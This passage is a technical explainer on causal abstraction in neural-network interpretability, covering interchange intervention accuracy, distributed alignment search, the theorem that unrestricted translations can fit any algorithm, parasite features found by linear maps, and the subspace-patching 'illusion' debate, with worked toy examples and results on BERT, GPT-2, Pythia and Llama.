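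The table reports scores on the training examples, from the best of three runs. Overfitting is a minor worry for these small networks, because a rotation of 16 neurons has only 120 free parameters, far too few to memorize 640,000 examples. The paper also reports results on untrained networks, where the method did raise the score when the hidden layers were very large.

The second experiment used BERT, an older language model, further trained on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. The model had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi", and a negation reverses the direction of the implication. The algorithm had one variable for whether the word in the first sentence implies its replacement in the second, and another for whether there is a negation. IIA was 100%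 when each variable was matched to 256 of the 768 dimensions in layer 9.

That score is weaker evidence than the first because it was again measured on the training examples. A rotation of 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters, and the training set had 24,000 examples. The baseline is also doubtful, because the scores for the search over windows are identical to those in the first experiment in all nine columns, which looks like a copying error.

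Geiger and colleagues then tested whether the subspaces they had found could be split further. They trained a second rotation inside the subspace for the relation between the two words, and it separated the first word from the second with an IIA of up to 98%. So the model seemed to store the two words there rather than whether one implies the other. The same test on the small networks scored about 50%, so those networks seem to represent whether a pair matches without keeping track of the objects. A perfect IIA for "the model computes this relation" is thus consistent with a model that only stores what it needs to compute the relation later.

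### Recent uses on language models

Pîslar and colleagues used the method to trace how their GPT-2 small model adds three numbers. Up to layer 4, they could find each of the three numbers separately. At layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, the sum of the first two numbers scored better than the other partial sums. They attribute this to the order of the tokens, since the model can use the first number when it processes the second but cannot yet use the third. The variable for the total scored 100% at every layer, but this doesn't show how the network computes the answer, because the variable is equal to the answer.

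None of the algorithms with a partial sum was fully accurate in the middle layers. An IIA of 70% is hard to interpret, since the algorithm could be mostly right or completely misleading. The researchers therefore use different algorithms for different inputs. They run interchange interventions between all pairs of inputs in both directions, then assign each algorithm as many inputs as possible while keeping its IIA on those inputs above a threshold. The remaining inputs go to the trivial algorithm, which computes the answer in one step. They call the share of inputs that a non-trivial algorithm covers the strength of the hypothesis.

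A second task, evaluating short logical formulas, had only 64 inputs. At an IIA threshold of 100%, single algorithms covered at most half of them, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At 80%, every algorithm covered all inputs, so combining them made no difference. Combining algorithms makes the claims more precise, but the method sorts inputs by whether the interventions worked. It does not give a rule for which algorithm the network would use on a new input, or explain why it would switch.

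Feucht and colleagues also used distributed alignment search in the swaps that traced a calculation to layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. In one kind of test, they copied the subspace for the starting month from a question about six months after October into a question about two months after April. If that subspace holds the starting month, the answer should become December, two months after October. For months, weekdays and hours, the subspaces for both terms of the question scored above 95% just before layer 18's MLP. Just after it, the score for the starting month was about 80 points lower, and the subspace for the answer scored 100%.

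These scores don't show which calculation the model performs. For "six months after August", it could add within a cycle of 12 months, or it could first compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then turn 14 into February. Both algorithms give the same answers. To tell them apart, the researchers copied results from one task into another. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months should produce February if the model uses ordinary sums. This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention. For weekdays and hours, it also worked in at least 40% of cases.

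Copying in the other direction, from a question about months into an addition problem, produced the ordinary sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14, as correct. Sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers although both stand for September, which a variable for the month alone could not have done. For "twenty months after October", which the model gets wrong, the copied value was often the correct sum, 30. Across all the month questions the model got wrong, the copied value was the correct sum in 63% of interventions, so the error often comes after the addition.

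A different kind of intervention also supports the result. The 28 addition neurons are those in layer 18's MLP that write most strongly into the answer subspace. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero lowered it only to 86%. The findings cover one model and questions that count forwards.

### Testing the test

Nobody knows a trained network's right algorithm in advance, so it is hard to say how often a wrong one gets a high IIA. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares more than thirty measures on ten systems with known explanations. The systems include a gas of simulated particles, a predator–prey simulation, the MOS 6502 processor and a transformer with weights written by a compiler. For each system, the paper also creates wrong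 explanations by changing the model, the map or the conditions under which it should hold.

Measures that only compare outputs or look for information in the activations did not reliably separate right explanations from wrong ones, while measures based on causal abstraction did better. In six further experiments, each with one subtle planted failure, IIA detected two of the failures, and the researchers' own measure, the causal abstraction error, detected all six. The causal abstraction error samples high-level interventions, randomly chooses low-level values that translate to them, and compares the results. It also disturbs low-level variables that the explanation leaves out, and versions without this step missed two of the six failures.

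The last step makes the measure stricter than constructive abstraction as Geiger and colleagues define it. The measure would reject an explanation of the maximum network that leaves out Y₃, whereas their definition allows it. The right standard depends on the claim, but a claim that the left-out neurons play no part in a behaviour should have to pass the stricter test.

Méloux and colleagues also measured how many interventions it takes to find rare errors. They tested an explanation of a transformer that ranks the numbers in a list. The explanation is wrong only when the first number is the smallest, which happens one time in n for a list of length n. Detecting the mistake with 95% power took about 2.5n interventions, regardless of the transformer's size. For most of the other systems they selected, about 30 interventions were enough.

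IIA remains useful because calculating it only requires copying activations from one run to another, which is possible in any network. The causal abstraction error requires a complete map from low-level to high-level values that the tester can run backwards, and the researchers wrote those maps by hand. Neither measure tests whether the map is reasonable, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a contrived map can also pass their test if it is complex enough.

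## Why an unrestricted translation can fit any algorithm

Nearly every network has contrived maps that pass interchange tests. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, given any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, some translation makes the algorithm fit the network. They call this match an input-restricted distributed abstraction. "Distributed" means that each layer has its own bijective translation, and each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of translated variables. "Input-restricted" means that interventions only use values copied from runs on real inputs, including runs that already contain such an intervention. The theorem therefore covers every intervention that could be sampled to measure IIA.

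### The five assumptions

| Assumption | In plain words | How plausible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One could list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends | True of texts and digital images, but not of arbitrary real-valued vectors |
| No collisions | Two different inputs never give the same hidden state in any layer | Proved, with probability 1, for transformers with random weights and no rounding. A ReLU layer, which turns negative numbers into 0, can break it |
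| Reachable answers | In every layer, each answer has some hidden state from which the network clearly prefers it | Can fail for very large vocabularies, but language models seem able to produce every token in practice |
| Enough room | Each variable of the algorithm gets a neuron in a suitable layer, and every layer has a neuron to spare | True of small algorithms and large networks |
| Correct network | The network solves the task | Usual in practice, because few people look for an algorithm in a network that fails |

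Sutter and colleagues also checked for collisions in a small trained network and found none among 1.28 million random inputs. If the algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof also requires later layers to keep apart the hidden states that interventions create, and a check on ordinary inputs doesn't cover those states.

### The construction with four inputs

Suppose a network copies two input bits, x₁ and x₂, into its hidden neurons, so H₁ = x₁ and H₂ = x₂. It outputs 1 if H₁ is above ½ and 0 otherwise, so it returns the first bit and ignores the second.

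A roundabout algorithm for the same task uses a variable B that is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. It outputs x₂ if B = 0 and the opposite of x₂ if B = 1, which always gives x₁. Nothing in the network computes whether the bits differ, but we can build a translation under which the algorithm passes every interchange intervention.

We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. The translation replaces the neurons with two new variables, U and W. We align U with B and leave W unaligned.

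1. Translate the hidden state of input k to U = k and W = k. Each new variable then identifies the input by itself. The alignment reads B = 1 if U is 2 or 3, and B = 0 if U is 1 or 4.
2. Copying U from source j into base i gives U = j and W = i. If i and j differ, no input produces this pair, so we may choose which neuron values it translates back to. We choose H₁ to be the algorithm's answer and H₂ to be 10j + i.

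| Base | Source | (U, W) | Algorithm | (H₁, H₂) | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | B = 1, x₂ = 0, output 1 | (1, 21) | 1 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | B = 0, x₂ = 0, output 0 | (0, 41) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | B = 0, x₂ = 0, output 0 | (0, 13) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 4) | B = 0, x₂ = 1, output 1 | (1, 14) | 1 |

The value 10j + i is different for each of the 12 new pairs, so no two pairs share a hidden state. We can match up all the remaining points of the plane in any one-to-one way. The resulting bijection has an IIA of 100% on all 16 combinations of base and source.

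No linear translation can do this. With (0, 0) as the base, the hidden state after the intervention would be a linear function of the source's bits. The algorithm outputs 1 for the sources (0, 1) and (1, 0), so each would have to raise H₁ above ½. The source (1, 1) would then raise H₁ above 1, but the algorithm outputs 0 for that source.

The general proof fills in the same kind of table for a countably infinite list of inputs, which gives only countably many recombined states. Each answer has uncountably many hidden states, because if the network gives an answer without a tie at one state, it gives the same answer at all states close enough to that one. So there is always an unused state with the right answer. If the algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof repeats this step for each layer. The spare variable, W in the example, carries everything that later layers need, since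 no intervention overwrites it.

Each layer has its own bijection, so the theorem does not need translations that mix a variable with its parents. It does need the layers to be ordered, because the choices in one layer build on those in earlier layers. Sutter and colleagues assume that both the network and the algorithm are acyclic, and leave cyclic models to future work. A cyclic model may have no solution or several after an intervention, so there may be no single state to map to the right answer.

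### Learned translations on the equality task

Filling in the table takes complete knowledge of the network and the algorithm. To find out whether gradient descent can find such translations too, Sutter and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiments with distributed alignment search, in which a small network compares two pairs of objects. They used a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons and compared three classes of maps:

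- the identity, which keeps the neurons as they are and searches for the best group
- an orthogonal matrix, as in the original experiments
- a reversible network with ten layers

They trained the matrix and the reversible network on 1.28 million interventions, and scored every map on 10,000 new ones.

Mapping the algorithm's variables to whole neurons generally gave the lowest IIA. The orthogonal matrix reproduced the earlier pattern, with IIA falling sharply in the third layer both for the algorithm that compares both pairs and for the one that compares only the left pair. With the reversible network, IIA was close to 100% in every layer. The drop with the orthogonal matrix had looked like evidence that the network merges its comparisons into an answer by the third layer. The non-linear result shows that the third layer still holds enough information for a flexible map to set each comparison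 separately, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information.

They then tried the same maps on networks with random weights, which can't do the task. The most complex maps, which were reversible networks, still reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. Simpler maps reached high scores only as the network's training progressed.

A further experiment had a known right answer. The task was to decide whether, among three pairs of objects, the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. One algorithm, "and-or-and", checks the left and middle pairs together, checks the middle and right pairs together, and returns true if either check succeeds. The other, "and-or", checks the middle pair and separately checks whether either outer pair matches. The researchers trained one network to store the variables of the first algorithm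 in its second layer, and another network to store those of the second. These are the approximate IIA scores in that layer:

| Network trained to use | Linear map, "and-or-and" | Linear map, "and-or" | Reversible network, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and-or-and" | 100% | 75% | nearly 100% |
| "and-or" | 65% | 100% | 100% |

The linear map picked out the algorithm that the researchers had built in, and the reversible network could not tell the two apart.

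### An algorithm that stayed near 50%

On the equality task, no map fit the algorithm that stores the first object itself, without comparing it to anything. Its IIA stayed around 50% even with the reversible network. Because this seems to contradict the theorem, Sutter and colleagues varied the number of training interventions. With 1.28 million, IIA on the training data never exceeded 55%, but with 1,000 it exceeded 99%. The reversible network could therefore memorize a small set of interventions but not a large one, and the researchers concluded that it was too small to implement the complicated function in their proof.

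This function is complicated probably because training pushed hidden states that lead to the same answer close together, and a map that sets the first object has to separate them again. The two closest sampled inputs were about 0.085 apart. In the third layer, the two closest hidden states were only 0.0003 apart, while the two closest with different answers were 0.09 apart.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter and colleagues found the required translations strikingly hard to identify, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That is accurate for this algorithm, but the reversible networks did learn the translations for the others.

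### Language models that cannot do the task

The next experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, on a task called indirect object identification. The prompt names two people, one of whom gives something to the other, as in "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other name.

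Of the models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Reversible networks nevertheless aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The interchange intervention accuracy was perfect for models with random weights but lower for the two smallest models after training, possibly because their hidden states had become too similar to one another.

The theorem does not predict this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task and an untrained model does not. The construction still explains the result. In these tests, the value of the algorithm's variable always comes from another run, and the translation can send each recombined state to one where the model happens to prefer the right name. The model only needs to have such a state for each name. In the toy network, too, the translation determined the answers, and the network provided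 only a region where it outputs 1 and a region where it outputs 0.

For the largest model, the researchers also varied the complexity of the map and the amount of training. The model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps.

| Map | IIA over the course of the model's training |
|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | nearly perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
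| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | perfect only later in training |
| Orthogonal matrix | close to perfect only at the end |

The linear map's score roughly followed the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the linear map reflects the model's own computation, but they admit that they cannot justify this formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so it too may have learned part of the task.

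The results varied across five separately trained copies of this model. One copy never learned the task. Another learned the task, but even a complex map failed to align with that copy, which the researchers attributed to poor training of the map.

### Rocks that compute

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised a version of this problem when they argued that, on a simple account of computation, almost any object computes almost anything. Suppose a rock passes through states r₁, r₂ and r₃ as it warms in the sun, and a program passes through states s₁, s₂ and s₁. If we let r₁ and r₃ stand for s₁ and r₂ stand for s₂, then on this account the rock has run the program.

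David Chalmers replied that a system implements a computation only if its parts correspond to the parts of the computation and the causal relations between them match. This means that what the system would have done in other states matters. The rock fails because nobody has shown what it would have done if the program had been in a different state.

Geiger and colleagues point out that Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a stronger triviality argument because its translations meet causal requirements of this kind. Each variable of the algorithm has its own translated variables, and the match holds under interventions as well as in normal runs. A causal definition of implementation therefore doesn't prevent triviality if every translation is allowed.

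They accept this consequence. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after some translation from a chosen class. If the class is unrestricted, nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm it has room for. They argue that such an implementation still satisfies an interventionist account of causal explanation, because the translation gives perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms. They also suggest reading the proof as a recipe for control.

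In the toy example, this control is of little use because the experimenter has to work out the algorithm's answer before finding the neuron values for an intervention on B. Anyone who knows the answer can produce it by setting H₁ directly.

### Predicting new inputs

Geiger and colleagues distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. They think an unrestricted translation is nearly all one could ask for if the goal is only to explain one network's behaviour on a fixed list of inputs. But researchers usually want to predict what a network will do on inputs they have not tried, or after further training. The task is also often open-ended, such as summarizing texts.

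Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, such as two matching shapes and two matching faces. If the child does this by comparing the pictures within each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, provided the child can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or covered only shapes and faces. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how language models behave on new variants of a task, for example when a price appears in a different currency.

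The theorem does not guarantee that the translation works on new inputs. If we build the toy translation from only the first three inputs, the hidden state of the fourth input, (1, 1), is matched with whatever is left over. Copying its value of U into another run then gives the right answer only by luck. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting, and say that a map's ability to transfer to new data should be crucial to causal abstraction.

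Their own experiments show both the strength and the weakness of this criterion. In the main experiment on indirect objects, training and test sentences differed but could share names. When the researchers used separate sets of names for training and testing, the reversible network no longer worked on the untrained model, which cannot do the task. On the fully trained model, which can, it still scored 100%, and the orthogonal matrix scored fairly high.

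On the equality task, however, the test objects were already new random vectors, and the maps still reached over 80% on untrained networks. Comparing two vectors is a general rule that a flexible map can learn. A held-out test can therefore detect a map that has memorized its training data, but not necessarily one that has learned the task. Running the same search on an untrained network, as Sutter and colleagues did, is a useful control. If the score is just as high there, training the network has contributed nothing to it.

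One might also look for translations that push the network into states it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measures how far intervened states lie from natural ones and relates this distance to IIA on unfamiliar inputs. Distance alone would not reliably detect the toy translation, because rescaling can shrink it. The state (1, 21) is far from the natural states, whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, but replacing H₂ = 10j + i with (10j + i)/1000 would give (1, 0.021), which is close to (1, 0), and the IIA would still be 100%.

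### Simple translations that do the computing

Even a simple translation can do computation in place of the network. Geiger and colleagues give an example based on the algorithm for the two-pair task, where Y₁ and Y₂ record whether the first and second pairs match. A different circuit also computes whether the first pair matches, as D₁, but it computes the final answer, D₂, directly from all four inputs. Its output copies D₂, and nothing uses D₁.

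The translation sets Y₁ to D₁ and makes Y₂ true exactly when D₁ = D₂. This gives Y₂ the right value because the second pair matches exactly when the answer agrees with the first comparison. The map is a bijection and turns the circuit into exactly the algorithm. Setting Y₁ to true requires fixing D₁ at true in the original circuit and also replacing the mechanism of D₂ with "the second pair matches".

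Many people would say that this circuit does not really run the algorithm. A penalty for complicated maps would hardly rule out the translation, which consists of one comparison. A preference for simple causal graphs would not rule it out either, because the translated model has six arrows and the circuit has seven. Geiger and colleagues think people have this intuition because the algorithm explains the circuit poorly. For example, if D₂ came from a table of known combinations, someone relying on the algorithm would wrongly expect the circuit to succeed on a new shape. It would fail even if it could tell whether a pair of those shapes matches.

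Generalization therefore gives a reason to reject the algorithm here only on inputs outside the original four variables' ranges. Within those ranges, the circuit's and the algorithm's predictions match for every intervention the translation covers.

### Limiting the maps

The most common remedy is to allow only linear translations. The theorem does not apply to them, and the toy example showed that they can fail to fit an algorithm. But this restriction relies on the linear representation hypothesis. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, as a neuron holding 10a + b stores the digits a and b, a linear search would miss it. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because most searches have looked only for linearly stored variables.

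*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines a representation using linear maps into and out of each layer, and also requires that these maps not lengthen any vector. Such maps cannot magnify a tiny difference between two hidden states, like the gap of 0.0003 in the equality network, into a large one.

A search limited to restricted maps can clearly fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry in four-digit arithmetic, using two versions of a language model from different stages of training. The researchers trained a rotation on 1,024 pairs of problems, so that swapping one part of the hidden vector would swap the carry. On 64 new pairs, one version gave exactly the answer implied by the swapped carry once, and the other did so eight times. Scores on the data used to choose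 the rotation were also below 10%. This failure rules out little by itself, because the model may lack the variable, store it non-linearly or elsewhere, or store it in a way that the search missed. But because the method can fail, its successes are stronger evidence.

Linear maps are not a complete safeguard, since *Parasite Features* reports that they too can find variables that a network does not use.

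### Charging for complexity

One could allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers have debated whether to do the same for probes. In the toy network, a flexible probe could predict from H₁ and H₂ whether the bits differ, which the network never computes, but a linear probe could not. A complex probe may therefore score well because of what the probe itself computes, while a simple probe may score poorly only because the network stores the concept in a complicated form.

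Sutter and colleagues argue that interventions, which seemed to solve this problem by testing whether a network uses a concept, still have it because the score depends on the complexity of the translation. They call the choice between linear and unrestricted maps the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who uses linear maps may miss what the network does, but a high score with unrestricted maps is meaningless.

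Researchers who study probing tried several remedies. They trained the same probe on random labels to see how much it could memorize, reported the probe's complexity alongside its accuracy, measured how short a description of the labels could be with the probe's help, and used probes trained without labels. Sutter and colleagues say none of these settled the debate.

A penalty for complexity would count against the table in the proof, which needs n(n − 1) separate entries for n inputs and one copied variable. That is 12 entries for the four inputs of the toy network and 6,480 for the 81 inputs of the shapes task. A rotation has the same number of parameters however many inputs there are. But no theory determines how many points of IIA to deduct for an extra layer in the map, and a simple map can mislead too, as the circuit that computes its answer in one step shows. Sutter and colleagues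 recommend deciding case by case. Researchers with good reason to expect linear encoding should use linear maps, and others may have to examine how IIA changes with the map's complexity.

### Learning the algorithm from the network

Part of the freedom comes from fixing the algorithm first and searching for a map that fits it. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* reverses this order. It assumes that the low-level variables influence one another only through a few hidden factors, learns these factors from measurements, and uses them as the variables of the high-level model.

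Different sets of factors can account for the same arrows between low-level variables. The paper therefore also requires each factor to have anchors, which are low-level variables that influence only that factor, and others that only that factor influences. Researchers don't need to know in advance which variables are anchors. Under these assumptions, the factors are unique up to simple changes of description, so a researcher cannot choose them to fit a preferred algorithm.

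The method requires a strong assumption about the network's causal graph. The researchers tested the method on simulated systems with known answers and on one network that does arithmetic, where they could judge the result only by inspection. The method also takes the low-level variables as given, so translating the network first would restore the freedom to fit any algorithm.

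## Spurious features found by linear translations

Sutter and colleagues' theorem does not apply to linear maps, but *Parasite Features* shows how these maps can still find variables that a network does not use. Suppose one direction in a network's activations separates the inputs by some feature, and another direction affects the output. An invertible linear map can combine the two, and the result passes interchange interventions even if the network never connects them. The researchers call the result a parasite feature.

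### Joining two unrelated neurons

Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers correctly, and one of its layers contains the neurons D and S. D is between 1.1 and 1.3 if adding the ones digits produces a carry, and between −1.3 and −1.1 if it doesn't. No later neuron uses D. S stays between −0.4 and 0.4 on every addition problem, but later layers would add 10 to the answer if S were above 1 and subtract 10 if it were below −1. The network computes the sum in other neurons.

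The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately, and has a carry variable that raises the tens digit by one. To find this variable in the neurons D and S, we change coordinates to U = D and W = S − D. This linear map is invertible, because D = U and S = U + W. We align U with the carry. When we copy U from a source, W stays fixed, so S changes by as much as D does.

| Base | Source | (D, S) in the base | (D, S) in the source | (D, S) after copying U | Network's answer |
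|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 18 + 11 | (1.2, −0.3) | (−1.2, 0.1) | (−1.2, −2.7) | 81 |
| 18 + 11 | 27 + 64 | (−1.2, 0.1) | (1.2, −0.3) | (1.2, 2.5) | 39 |
| 27 + 64 | 35 + 48 | (1.2, −0.3) | (1.1, 0.2) | (1.1, −0.4) | 91 |
| 18 + 11 | 42 + 35 | (−1.2, 0.1) | (−1.3, 0.4) | (−1.3, 0) | 29 |

The algorithm gives the same answer in every row. But copying D while holding S fixed would do nothing. The whole effect comes from S, which changes only because the new variables keep S − D constant.

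### How well separated the inputs must be

Whether such a map exists depends on five quantities:

- t, the size S must exceed to change the answer (here 1)
- m, the largest size of S on ordinary inputs (0.4)
- g, the smallest distance from an ordinary value of S to the threshold (0.6)
- δ, a size that D exceeds on every input (1)
- w, the widest range of D among inputs of the same class (0.2)

A linear map can make S change by k times the change in D, for any number k. Copying between classes changes D by more than 2δ, and this must push S past the threshold from wherever it starts, so 2δk has to be at least m + t. Copying within a class changes D by at most w, and this must not push S across the threshold, so wk has to be less than g. A suitable k exists if

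$$\frac{g}{w} > \frac{m+t}{2\delta}$$

In the example, the left side is 3 and the right side is 0.7, so any k between them works. The table uses k = 1. By the theorem in *Parasite Features*, if two directions meet this condition and aren't parallel, some invertible linear map makes the algorithm fit the network. This holds even if the directions are perpendicular and the concepts are unrelated.

The proof tacitly assumes that the network's ordinary answers agree with the algorithm. Copying within a class doesn't change the answer, so the answer after copying is correct only if the original answer was.

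Rotations are harder to exploit because they cannot amplify a change. If we copy the component along (1, 1)/√2 instead of U, S changes by only half the sum of the differences in D and S between the two inputs. The researchers still prove the same result for rotations under stricter conditions: δ must exceed m + t, and w plus the range of S within a class must be less than 2g. The example does not meet the first condition, because δ = 1 and m + t = 1.4. If D were between 2.1 and 2.3 with a carry, and between −2.3 and −2.1 without one, both conditions would hold. Copying from (2.2, 0) into (−2.2, 0) would then give (0, 2.2), and the network would add 10. The printed proof subtracts the steering direction where it should add it, which would move the answer in the wrong direction, but the argument works once the sign is corrected.

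### Gender that controls verb number

The researchers first tested an implausible algorithm for English verb agreement, which uses a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They searched for the gender variable in Pythia-1b with two kinds of map. One was a rotation, trained as in distributed alignment search. The other was only slightly more flexible, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the new coordinates.

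They trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 new ones. The more flexible map gave gender strong control over the verb in many layers, most of all in layer 4. The rotation had a weaker and less consistent effect.

This experiment does not quite match the theorem. According to the algorithm, copying gender from one woman to another should produce a plural verb. But Pythia-1b normally uses a singular verb after "the woman", and the researchers trained the map to leave the verb unchanged in such cases. The experiment therefore shows only that a linear map can make gender switch the verb's number, not that the model fully matches the algorithm.

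Two other models gave mixed results. In Qwen2-1.5b, at the best layer, the more flexible map raised the odds of the intended verb form about 17-fold and a rotation raised them about 8-fold. In GPT2-medium, both maps raised the odds about 12-fold. Rotations may therefore find parasite features in real networks too, but the researchers leave this open.

### Carrying the one

A researcher might seriously propose the second algorithm. A benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that Llama 3.1 8B uses a carry variable when it adds two-digit numbers, but rotations had failed to find it. The more flexible map found it in layer 20. On new problems, copying the variable changed the answer by 10, as the algorithm predicts, with at least 96.6% accuracy.

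Two further experiments suggest that this variable is spurious. First, the researchers trained maps that use the same carry signal to change the answer by other amounts. This worked for every number from 1 to 9, again with at least 96.6% accuracy. For example, a map can make the carry turn 29 into 36, though carrying a one never adds 7.

Removing the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average. Although the subspace can control the answer, the model hardly needs it for addition.

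The researchers caution that networks can compensate for a removed part, so a small drop in accuracy is strong evidence, but not proof, that the network doesn't use the subspace. But the same model lost most of its accuracy on addition without the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified, so compensation has limits. Even if the variable in layer 20 is spurious, the model may still have a carry variable that it stores non-linearly.

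### Where ordinary inputs lie

To tell spurious features from faithful ones, the researchers plotted the two-dimensional space that each map found. They moved randomly chosen prompts to points across this space and recorded how the output changed at each point.

For both spurious features, the ordinary prompts form two separate groups, both in the middle of the plot, where the output does not change. The regions that change the output lie on either side, along the other diagonal. A plot of the toy network would look similar, with problems on the left or right depending on D and the regions that add or subtract 10 above and below them.

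For comparison, the same plot can be made for the number of the subject, which does determine the verb. Prompts with singular subjects are already in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects are in the region that produces plural ones, so the separating and steering directions can line up.

The plot is a promising test, but it has been tried on only two spurious features and one faithful one. The researchers also do not formally define "causally independent", the term they use for the directions that a parasite feature joins. They count two directions as independent if the concepts are unrelated in the training data, or if moving along one direction does not affect the boundary that the other sets. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated, but carrying a one and adding 10 are not, so the case against the carry variable depends on the experiments.

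### Why new test inputs do not expose them

In another experiment, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding. Overall, the sentiment is". The adjectives should determine whether the model continues with "positive" or "negative", but the researchers trained a map to link entertainment with "positive" and food with "negative". On test sentences with nouns and adjectives not in the training data, copying the noun's category raised the odds of the intended word 37-fold on average.

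A parasite feature doesn't depend on memorized examples, because the network separates concerts from breakfasts and has a direction that changes the sentiment. Both facts hold for new words, so the link between them also holds.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers had already debated a related problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network with an input x and three hidden neurons that hold (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, which equals x. Only the third neuron carries x to the output, because the output ignores the first and the second is always 0.

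Copying the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect on the output as copying the third neuron, although this direction does not include the third neuron. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The copied component depends on the source through the first neuron, which the output ignores, and changes the output through the second neuron, which is normally silent.

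They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They trained directions to represent which name comes first, and measured how much copying activations along these directions reduces the model's preference for the correct name. A 100% reduction means the preference is gone on average.

| What they copied | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP of layer 8 | 46.7% |
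| The same direction without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% |
| All activations of that MLP | −8% |
| Direction in the running sum after layer 8 | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the relevant attention heads ignore | 127.5% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes only 768 numbers, so later layers ignore at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction in the MLP is an illusion and the one in the running sum is real. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which supports this view. They recommend searching in the running sum and not relying on successful patching alone.

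In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reproduced the main pattern but rejected the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along dimensions that later layers ignore, so even a correct direction usually has an ignored part. In the toy network, removing this part from the third neuron's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along this shortened direction changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the correct direction would fail the test.

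This calculation depends on not rescaling the remaining direction to length 1. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the result worse, but it brings the output to exactly 5. It does the same for the spurious direction, which reaches 2.6 without rescaling. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in the toy network, with or without rescaling. The output uses only one combination of the hidden neurons, so every direction reduces to that combination once we remove the part the output ignores. GPT-2's MLP leaves 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish directions there.

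Wu and colleagues also object that the direction in the MLP has an IIA of only 4%, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a 50% reduction can be trivial, as when the probability of the correct name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. But GPT-2 initially favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a reduction of 46.7% brings this to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a substantial effect even though it rarely changes the answer.

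Part of the disagreement is about which variables to start from. Makelov and colleagues concede that after a suitable rotation of the three hidden neurons, the "illusory" direction plays the role of the third neuron, but they reply that in a real transformer, such a change of variables would have to mix an MLP's activations with the running sum.

A parasite feature can exist even if the network uses the separating direction for something else and other inputs activate the steering direction. Removing any part the network ignores would therefore not always expose the feature. The researchers regard the earlier illusions as a special case.

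### Activations that no input produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* studies, more generally, interventions that create states no input produces. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The paper proves that copying coordinates can create states outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. It also finds shifts away from the natural states with three common methods, including distributed alignment search.

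The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, at least for claims about what those layers compute as a whole. But it can activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs never use. In one example, a small network answers "A" if any of three hidden units is active. Adding the average difference between A inputs and B inputs to a B input changes the answer to "A", as intended. But in one of the two cases, the only active unit is the third, which no ordinary input activates. An extended version of the network has an extra context input. When that input is 0.9, the network normally still answers "B", but the same change makes it answer "C".

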